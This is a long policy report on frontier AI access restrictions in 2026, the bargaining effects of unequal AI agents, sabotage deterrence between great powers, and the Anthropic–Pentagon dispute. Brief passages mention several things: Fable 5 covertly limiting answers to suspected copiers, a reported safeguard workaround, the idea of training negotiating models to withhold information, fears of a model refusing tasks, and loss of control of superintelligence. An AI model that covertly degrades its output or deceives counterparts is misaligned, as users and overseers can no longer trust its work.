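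### The restrictions of 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. According to the research institute ORF Middle East, Anthropic proposed within weeks to raise the number to 120, but the White House blocked the plan, citing national security and a shortage of compute. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April with stricter safeguards, and vetted the cyber defenders who wanted its full hacking abilities.

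Anthropic expanded its scheme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In the same announcement, it said that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. One week later, it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards it called strong.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in early June. It asks developers to show unreleased frontier models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists stresses that the scheme is voluntary and that the order forbids compulsory licensing. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which the commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* calls "more than an entire product cycle".

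On 12 June the government used a much stronger power when it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

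Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. It adds that GPT-5.5 and other models on sale could do the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* mentions a second reported reason, that unauthorised people had got into the restricted models. That would be more serious than a narrow trick that works on a public model. Anthropic had an interest in playing the danger down, and the government's letter to the company gave no details that could settle the matter.

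Two weeks later, the government stepped in before a launch for the first time. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. The next day, about 20 companies got the model. OpenAI had already been showing it to officials for a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it was starting small at the government's request and planned a general release within weeks.

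Both restrictions ended quickly. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Four days later the Commerce Department dropped all its controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. The White House also cleared GPT-5.6, and *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives 9 July as the date of its general release.

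Google followed a similar pattern in the autumn. It gave a select group of cyber defenders access to Gemini 4 Carbon in late October. On 10 November it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

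| Model | First outside users | General sale | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, about 50 organisations | 9 June, as Claude Fable 5 | 63 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, about 20 companies | 9 July | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October, selected cyber defenders | 10 November | About two weeks |

At the frontier's current pace, a two-week wait leaves ordinary customers about half a point behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a small fraction of the gain from one model generation to the next.

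### Who decides now

In July, CNBC reported that the White House had begun to choose which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the labs had previously made that choice themselves. CNBC's sources said the government was using a new programme called Gold Eagle to approve the labs' partners, but the White House said participation was voluntary.

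On 4 August the leading developers met at the White House and agreed to a framework for reviewing frontier models. The government has kept the details secret, including the capability thresholds and the list of trusted partners who get early access, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The details were still secret in October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (2026) which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

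Critics on both sides of American politics say this amounts to licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the argument in June, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress has since made it too. They are right about the government's power. It can make a company withdraw its best product within hours, so it hardly needs to make its requests compulsory. So far, though, officials have used this power only briefly. In the two cases where they are known to have kept a model from general customers, sales began or resumed within three weeks.

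Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with transparent procedures and technical grounds. Such a law would benefit the company and its customers, who had no warning in June, by letting them plan ahead.

In December 2026, Anthropic offers its strongest announced model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block or limit its abilities in risky areas. Security teams and life scientists must pass vetting to use Mythos. In practice, developers choose what to offer and on what terms, and the government can stop them without publishing its reasons.

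### Reasons to hold back

In the May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht predicted that selective access would become normal. Leicht expects each new model to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American, and then to firms that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else would get it some months later, mostly through limited products such as chatbots, and would have unrestricted use only once its successor was on the way.

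The first half of this forecast has been more accurate than the second. Officials and selected companies got GPT-5.6 before anyone else. But other customers got it two weeks later, and Google gave paying developers direct access to Gemini 4 Carbon on the same day that its chatbot subscribers got the model.

Developers most often cite fear of misuse as their reason for delaying a release, since a delay lets defenders repair flaws before criminals can find them. Leicht points out that security agencies may want a delay so that they can exploit flaws before anyone repairs them. An agency that keeps a stock of secret software flaws for spying would want to know which of them a new model can find, so that it can use those first.

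Developers also worry about distillation. Leicht doubts that a company can earn back its research costs if rivals can copy each model within six months. In June, Anthropic apologised after it emerged that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users the company suspected of trying to copy it. This kind of defence leaves honest customers unable to tell whether they are getting the full model. But the fear of distillation is a better reason to vet customers than to withhold a model from all of them. The Chinese labs that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude had relied on thousands of fraudulent accounts, which strict identity checks would make much harder to open.

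Developers have a reason to turn away even customers they trust, because computing power is limited. Microsoft can sell another copy of Windows at almost no cost, but a lab that serves another country has to find the chips. Leicht therefore thinks that a large market gives a country less bargaining power over AI than it did over ordinary software. When the essay appeared, Anthropic was so short of chips that it was looking for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including those of its rival xAI. Cheaper computing doesn't solve the problem, because it lowers the cost of last year's abilities while the newest models become more expensive to run.

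A shortage of chips also gives a lab more reason to keep its best model for itself. Suppose a lab earns $3 from customers for each hour of a chip's time and can rent another chip for $2 an hour. Each hour it sells then pays for an hour and a half of research, so selling lets it do more research. If it can't rent more chips at a reasonable price, each hour it sells is an hour it can't use for research. The lab then has to choose between the revenue and the research, and the research time becomes more valuable as AI gets better at research. A lab is therefore most likely to keep its best model for itself if chips are scarce and AI can do much of the research.

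Rivalry adds to this incentive, since a competitor could also use the model for research. Governments have rivals too, and Leicht expects American officials to use access to AI as leverage in unrelated disputes, and perhaps to give American firms first claim on American AI when supply is short. Members of Congress have similarly proposed giving Americans the right of first refusal on American chips. The June order already based access on nationality rather than on how securely each customer could use the model.

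### Reasons to keep selling

Revenue is the most obvious reason for a lab to sell its strongest model. Anthropic objected to the June order partly because it meant recalling a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But a lab that needs revenue may not have to sell its best model, because customers would keep buying improved versions of an older one as long as nobody offered anything better.

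Competition makes that strategy risky. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale 16 days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and a customer who wanted the best available model could switch. Competitors also took advantage of the ban on Fable 5. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that the Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models that nobody could take away. According to Lawfare, foreign users' trust will be hard to regain even though the government reversed the ban.

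Open-weight developers gain from every delay. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, and within a day it had displaced Fable at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models, Chinese models accounted for over 45% of the tokens used each week in April, up from under 2% in October 2024. ORF Middle East, which reports these figures, argues that such models are already good enough for most business tasks. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most, and many large companies buy directly from the labs, so the 45% overstates the Chinese share of the whole market.

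Labs may keep their restrictions short because open-weight models catch up quickly. Raschka put open-weight models 93 days behind closed ones in early December. If open-weight developers keep catching up while a closed model is restricted, a two-week restriction would use up roughly 15% of the time its maker has a better model to sell. A nine-week restriction, like the one on Mythos Preview, would use up about two-thirds. The loss would be smaller if open-weight developers depend on distillation, because they can't start copying a model until they can use it.

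Commercial pressure makes free or subsidised access for defenders harder to sustain. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that labs which sell shares to the public may struggle to keep paying for it, and wants the government to fund it. If nobody does, labs may increasingly select the users who can pay the most.

Competition protects customers' access to the strongest models only when labs decide separately whether to sell them. A lab that withholds its model while others sell theirs loses business to them, but if the government restricts all American labs equally, none loses business to another. The pressure to release would then come from abroad, mostly from Chinese open-weight models.

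### Whether open-weight releases will continue

Open-weight models are the only source of strong AI that an American order can't cut off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. But developers decide anew whether to publish the weights of each new model, and the developers of the best open-weight models answer to the Chinese government.

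So far Beijing has had good reasons to let Chinese developers publish their models' weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) says that open releases help make up for China's shortage of compute. They also give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for, and take advantage of the United States' lack of legal tools for regulating published weights. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* points out that the government could stop these releases whenever it wanted, which suggests that officials had not considered them a serious problem.

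That may be changing. Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as a ban on public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Nine days after the Reuters report, in July, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. But by August, Cheung and Wang saw Beijing moving towards a tiered system in which companies could freely release basic models, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

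On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Few open-weight models are likely to fall into those groups. But the draft also targets top-ranked foundation models, according to the title of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). These models keep the lag between open and closed models short.

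According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but would exempt access through an interface that the developer runs. A Chinese lab could still sell foreigners access to its models this way, as OpenAI does, but a foreign bank might no longer be able to run the newest Chinese model on its own computers. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models.

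The draft could end open releases or only delay them, depending on details that are not final. Global Times, a state newspaper, quotes experts who say companies can still export restricted technologies if they comply with the rules. If the controls applied to a model only while it was near the top of the rankings, its developer could publish the weights once better models overtook it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared. The draft therefore did not stop releases immediately, but a company that expected a ban might also hurry to publish before it took effect.

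American open-weight models could only partly replace Chinese ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the US review plan exempts lower-cost open models. They also have support from industry, including Microsoft's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open-weight models to the open-source software on which most of the internet runs. But in early December the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far behind as the best Chinese one.

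If Chinese labs stopped releasing open-weight models, their existing ones would remain available, but the lag between open and closed models would grow until American open-weight models overtook the Chinese ones. That would take about 12 weeks if the American models' lag behind closed models stayed the same. An institution that depends on open-weight models would be considerably worse off but would still get new ones.

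### Five causes of an access gap

Even when a model is on sale, the staff of the lab that made it may be able to do more with it than outsiders can. An access gap between a lab and everyone else can have five causes:

| Cause | What it means for an outsider | How much it matters in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-release | The lab never offers the model | Little, as far as outsiders can tell |
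| Delay | The model arrives weeks or months after staff get it | Moderately |
| Safeguards | The model refuses or limits some kinds of work | A great deal in cybersecurity and biology, little elsewhere |
| Cost and rate limits | The outsider can't run the model as much as staff can | A great deal for heavy users |
| Tuning methods | Staff can adapt the model to their own tasks | Probably little |

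Most users will hardly notice the safeguards. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. For its hacking and protein-design tests, however, Anthropic publishes only the Mythos scores. For some users, safeguards are the tightest limit. A water company that wants to test its own defences has to pass the vetting process or use a weaker model.

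A model's conditions of use can also exclude an institution. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, and in June it required the same for Fable 5. A court or tax office may not be allowed to accept this. Anthropic is preparing a system that stores the data on the customer's infrastructure, which would remove much of the difficulty.

Cost matters more as institutions move from chatbots to agents. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 officials whose agents each produce a million tokens a day. At Mythos 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, this would cost $400,000 a day, or $100 million over 250 working days, not counting the text the agents read. Gemini 4 Carbon would cost half as much at the price Google set for December. A faster version of Mythos 5.2 costs twice the standard price, so a rich institution can also buy speed. Lab staff need chips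 too, but their employer pays the cost of the chips rather than the retail price of tokens.

Release delays currently put outsiders up to about half a model generation behind. Customers got GPT-5.6 about six weeks after OpenAI began showing it to officials, a delay equal to less than two ECI points of progress. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 105 days before Fable 5 went on sale, which equals about four points. If research sped up, the same delays would leave outsiders much further behind.

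Tuning probably matters least because labs already sell models trained to do coding and office work well. Lab staff can train a model further on their own problems, but these are mostly in software and AI research. A pensions regulator would gain little from a model OpenAI had tuned to design AI experiments. It might gain more from tuning an open-weight model on its own cases, which it can do if it has the engineers.

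Non-release would become the most serious of the five if labs adopted it, because the gap would grow for as long as the leader stayed ahead. Even in the case of Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic tightly restricted access, a closely related model was on general sale within nine weeks. Labs may have other models they never intend to sell, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

On 12 June, customers lost a model they were already using, and none of these causes fits that case. An institution can plan for a known delay or price much more easily than for a sudden withdrawal.

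### What to watch

The time between a model's first outside use and its general sale is the simplest measure to track. SemiAnalysis found that the leading labs now release a model every 51 days on average. If restrictions regularly lasted longer than that, ordinary customers would stay at least one release behind the selected users. Mythos Preview's restriction lasted longer than 51 days, but the two later restrictions were far shorter.

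In the United States, it matters whether Congress replaces the secret framework with a public one. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The article suggests officials could keep their hacking tests classified but publish a rule that developers can use to tell whether a model needs review. Foreign customers would also be able to see from the rule which models they might lose.

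In China, the final text of the export controls should make clear whether publishing a model's weights counts as exporting it. The behaviour of Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would be a better sign than the text. If all three offered their next flagship models only through their own servers, users of open-weight models would start to fall behind, regardless of what the law said.

If a lab announced a major advance, gave no date for selling it, and lost no customers as a result, that would be the clearest warning that the strongest models were leaving the market. A lab can delay a product without losing business only if its competitors have nothing as good to sell or are also holding back their best models.

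## What unequal capability does to bargaining

An older model is often good enough for a fixed task, such as translating a treaty, but not for a contest such as a negotiation, where the other side can adapt to the model's weaknesses. Suppose a supplier's AI drafts a contract and a ministry's older AI checks it. The supplier can probably buy access to the ministry's model, test each draft on it, and send a version with costly clauses that the model fails to flag.

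Some parts of a negotiation are still fixed tasks. The ministry needs to know what the contract obliges it to do and whether signing is better than walking away, and an older model may answer both questions well enough. But the ministry's share of the gains from the deal depends on how its AI compares with the supplier's.

### Experiments with unequal agents

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a one-week market at its San Francisco office in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and at what price. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals by themselves. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

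Anthropic also ran three research versions of the market without telling the participants. According to ForkLog, every participant in two of the four markets had an agent running Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each participant was randomly assigned either Opus 4.5 or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices. Enterprise DNA reports that, across 161 such items, sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more per item. Buyers with Opus saved $2.45, according to AI Analyse. The average deal was worth about $22, so each difference was roughly 12% of the price.

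People with the weaker agent did not notice that they were doing worse. Someone who sells a bicycle for $60 can't tell that a better agent would have sold it for $67. Anthropic saw the difference only because it ran the same market several times. If institutions don't notice such losses either, they have little reason to buy a better model, and the gap can persist even when one is available. A purchasing office could check for these losses by having two models negotiate the same contract in a simulation.

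Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the stronger model, and colleagues trading ping-pong balls may bargain less hard than companies do. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of agents that buy and sell consumer goods, found a smaller effect. Buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose agent was equally strong. At that rate, a government that buys $10 billion of supplies a year would still pay an extra $200 million.

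*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models on supply contracts. Among the weakest models, one side accepted a loss-making contract in 22.4% of agreed deals, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. A mid-tier model is therefore good enough to avoid a plainly bad deal. Which side tended to get the larger share of the profit depended partly on who had developed the models.

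In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), AI agents that had information the other side lacked got less of the gains, contrary to what economists would expect. This happened with all five models tested, and most strongly with the two from Anthropic. The informed agents may have revealed too much. If so, a strong model's honesty can cost its owner money, and a less scrupulous owner might train the model to withhold information.

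In *Agentic Inequality*, first published in October 2025, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue that agents create a new kind of inequality because they compete directly with one another. A person with a better negotiating agent gains at a neighbour's expense, whereas having better accounting software doesn't make the neighbour's software worse. The paper distinguishes three kinds of inequality: whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. A company with thousands of agents could haggle with every supplier at once, which no human team could do.

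Using more agents can partly make up for having weaker ones. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that several limited agents can outperform one better agent, especially if they use different models and tools. Adding more copies of the same agent helps much less, because they tend to produce the same ideas. An institution with an older model could therefore run several different models on an important negotiation. Sharp and colleagues also expect cheap consumer agents to help people compare prices and spot deceptive offers, which could reduce the advantage that companies already have over their customers.

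### What each side can do without a deal

Skill at haggling affects how two parties divide the gains, but each side's outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail, can matter more. Suppose a deal is worth S in total, and without it one party would get a and the other b. A common rule in bargaining theory gives each party its outside option plus half of what remains:

first party's share = a + (S − a − b)/2 = (S + a − b)/2

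If a deal is worth 100 and each party's outside option is worth 20, each party gets 50. If one party's option rises to 50, that party gets 65 and the other gets 35, although the deal is still worth 100. This could happen when a company buys an AI strong enough to write the software it now buys from a supplier. The supplier then has to lower its price, even if the company never uses the AI to replace that software.

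| First party's option | Second party's option | Division of what remains | First party gets | Second party gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | Equal | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 60% to the first party | 56 | 44 |
| 50 | 20 | Equal | 65 | 35 |
| 50 | 35 | Equal | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| 80 | 20 | Nothing remains | 80 | 20 |

In the second row, the first party's more capable agent wins 60% of what remains, which gains its owner six points, compared with 15 from a better outside option. Weaker parties can also gain by improving their outside options, as the fourth row shows. A ministry that raises the value of its own option from 20 to 35, perhaps by keeping an open-weight model ready to use, gets 7.5 points more from its supplier without switching. In the last row, the first party can do so well alone that it has no reason to make a deal. People who expect a small lead to compound fear that the leading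 AI developers, or the leading state, will reach this point.

Under another rule, an outside option matters only if it beats what the party would get without it, so an option worth 50 changes nothing when an equal split already gives its owner 50. The economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested both rules on people in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), and the second predicted behaviour better. It applies when taking the option ends the talks. The first rule fits better when each side can keep using its fallback while the talks continue, as an agency can with its old software. An open-weight model therefore gives its user more bargaining power if it is already running than if its user only plans to run it.

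AI negotiators don't always use the bargaining power they have. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models bargain over a house. In one version, the buyer wanted to pay $225,000, could pay up to $235,000, and had a growing family and no other house to consider. Other versions changed the balance of power, but two of OpenAI's small models still kept settling near $225,000. These models are old by now, but an institution that lets an agent negotiate should check that the agent presses harder when the institution has a good alternative.

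### Promises that a stronger party cannot make

Outside options can also change, and a party that expects to become much weaker may refuse a deal that looks fair today. The political scientist James Fearon described this as a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so some peaceful division should always be better for both sides than fighting. They may fight anyway if a rising state can't credibly promise to respect the division once it is stronger. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power create this danger, because the rising state can't offer enough now to make up for what its rival will lose later.

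Suppose two states share something worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 50 whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450 to each state, while an equal split is worth 500, so both prefer peace.

But suppose one state's AI will reduce the other's chance of winning to 10% next year. Fighting over the remaining nine years would then be worth only 0.1 × 900 − 50 = 40 to the weaker state, and the stronger one would have no reason to leave it more than that. Even if the stronger state gave up the whole first year's benefit, the weaker one would get only 140 by waiting, compared with 450 by fighting now. In this example, the weaker state would fight even if its chance of winning were about to fall only from 50% to 44%.

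Faster AI research makes this problem worse because power can shift further before the parties finish negotiating. The frontier currently advances about a generation every seven and a half months, and a serious treaty can take years to negotiate.

Ministries and companies that expect to lose bargaining power can act before they lose it. A regulator that expects to fall behind the companies it supervises might impose strict licence conditions while it can still enforce them. A customer that expects its supplier to need its business less in future could insist on a long contract now. These precautions may be reasonable, but they can do harm if the expected gap never appears.

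A leader can make its promise more credible by handing over something it can't take back, such as a copy of its model that runs on the follower's own computers. The copy will become outdated, though, so it protects the follower better against a sudden loss of access than against a growing capability gap.

### Sabotage between great powers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to states. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state comes close to building superintelligence, its rivals will expect it either to dominate them or to lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten the rivals, which gives them a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could start with cyberattacks on training runs and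 escalate to bombing data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think the great powers are already in it. They hope the threat of sabotage will stop any state from trying to gain sole control of superintelligence. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to build data centres away from cities, be more open about their projects, and make clear how they would escalate.

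The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, but a state that relies on MAIM has to strike before its rival has attacked anyone, so it needs to know how far the rival's project has progressed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't see this well enough, and might miss a real breakthrough or launch an attack because of a false alarm. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make a related case in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

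Arnold's objection is strong, because labs disclose very little about their internal models, and satellites can photograph a data centre but not the algorithms running in it. The objection weakens the case that MAIM would bring stability more than it weakens MAIM as a prediction of what states will do. A government that can't tell how far along its rival is might strike earlier to be safe, as the commitment problem would suggest.

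### Four scenarios for middle powers

Most countries could not sabotage a frontier project in the United States, and many depend on American protection. They have to bargain for access instead. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that their best strategy depends on two things. One is how fast frontier AI improves. The other is the "frontier premium", how much better the best systems are than open-source or other cheap alternatives. Together these give four scenarios. Carnegie defines Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large premium, and the names of the other three suggest how they fit the remaining combinations:

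| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Likely problem for a middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The United States can withhold AI that nobody else can supply |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Good AI is available, but institutions must change quickly to use it |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Some countries get better AI than others, but have time to negotiate |
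| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Countries that use ordinary AI well get ahead |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, labs learn to prevent distillation, and export controls keep China short of chips. The US government would then have the means and the motive to ration the best models. American security agencies would push for strict limits, and allied governments might get privileged access while the public got little.

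The premium varies so much between tasks that a country can face more than one of these scenarios at once. As of December 2026, open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones overall, so a ministry that wants to summarise documents faces a small premium. But in July the best open-weight model was still far behind the best American ones at exploiting browser flaws, so the same country's cyber defence agency may already face something like Chokepoint World.

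### What middle powers can do

Carnegie considers leverage over the AI supply chain useful in almost every future, and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the bargaining formula, a party gains as much from lowering the other side's outside option by ten points as from raising its own by ten. The Netherlands can lower America's outside option without building a frontier model, because American labs would suffer without ASML's machines.

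Few countries have anything comparable to ASML's machines. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* names critical minerals and computing infrastructure as Australia's immediate strengths and recommends partnerships with countries such as Japan, South Korea and France. It compares frontier models to weapons that Washington might or might not share. Australia could buy the F-35 fighter but not the more closely guarded F-22. Minerals probably provide weaker leverage than ASML's machines, since a buyer can often find another mine.

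A country that cuts off supplies also hurts its own exporters and invites retaliation, so the threat works best if the country never has to carry it out. Leicht argues that economic ties can secure access only while AI remains mainly a civilian technology. If governments come to treat AI as a military technology, they may refuse to share it even at a high economic cost. A middle power would then need leverage over something the leading country's security depends on, such as advanced chips.

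Almost no middle power can build a frontier model alone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and that costs at the leading edge multiply by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a frontier model would cost 8 to 43 times as much in three years. A middle power could much more easily run existing models on its own computers, under its own laws and with its own data, which Woodward and Rogoyski treat as an achievable form of sovereignty.

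Middle powers could also pool their money. In an interview that Tom Reed summarises, Leicht proposes that a group of allied democracies spend about $500 billion over four years on their own frontier models. The project would have much of the freedom of a private company, but treasuries would have to fund it as they fund warplanes, without expecting a profit. Leicht expects the United States to resist, perhaps with tariffs or by cutting off chips, and suggests threatening to restrict supplies such as ASML's machines in return. The group would therefore need supply-chain leverage as well as money. Members would also have to agree on who controls the model, because an ally that could lose access to it would still be dependent on a supplier.

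Aligning with a superpower may be the most rational choice for states with urgent security needs or few engineers, according to Chatham House. They get advanced technology quickly without paying to develop it. But they have few options if the superpower's priorities change, and may have to accept its standards and values.

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) prioritizes adoption, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Adoption brings benefits sooner than building models does, but the dependence it creates can worsen a country's outside option.

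The bargaining formula gives a rough way to compare the two effects. Suppose adoption raises the value of a deal with an AI supplier from 100 to 140, while the country's outside option falls from 20 to zero because it has given up some of its old procedures. If the supplier's outside option stays at 20, the country's share rises from 50 to 60. If the country's outside option instead falls to −20 because its offices can no longer work without AI, its share is still 50 and it gains nothing from adoption. The country therefore gains from adoption as long as its outside option falls by less than the value of the deal rises. It can limit that fall by keeping a second supplier or an open-weight model ready to use.

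Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several of these measures: guarantees of access, local computing, open-weight models as a hedge, regional pooling, investment in skilled people, and ordinary cyber security. Open-weight models are a better hedge than many people assume. In July, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. But this hedge also depends on politics, as China's draft export controls show.

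This mixed strategy suits most middle powers better than a single large bet because its cheap parts help in all four scenarios. Guarantees of access are its weakest part. After the June directive cut off foreign users, businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy, and a future administration could break a written promise too. A guarantee is more credible if the other side would lose something by breaking it, so a country with supply-chain leverage should use that leverage to get one. For other countries, local computing and a tested fallback are probably worth more than a guarantee.

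### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had the most public dispute so far between a frontier AI company and its government. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it developed. Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

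The January raid in which US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, changed how officials saw the restrictions. Afterwards, an Anthropic executive asked the software company Palantir whether Claude had helped in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that he had worried the software might fail or refuse a task in the next operation. He realised that the department was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

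Officials therefore knew that their outside option was poor. In mid-February, one of them told Axios that the department might cut ties with Anthropic but would need "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Nine days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. Negotiators have good reason to exaggerate their outside options, so Michael's later account is more believable than Hegseth's.

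| Party | What it could withhold or impose | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New models, technical help, and permission for the two uses | It could not change, watch or switch off models already on military systems |
| Defense Department | Its contracts, Anthropic's business with military contractors, and legal penalties | It needed months to replace Claude |

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of its models. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply chain risk, a measure meant for sources that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models without restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since the department would have been calling the company a danger to national security in one case and essential to it in the other. They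 make more sense as ways to deter Anthropic from refusing.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Both allowed a transition of up to six months, which suggests roughly how long the department thought it needed to replace Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

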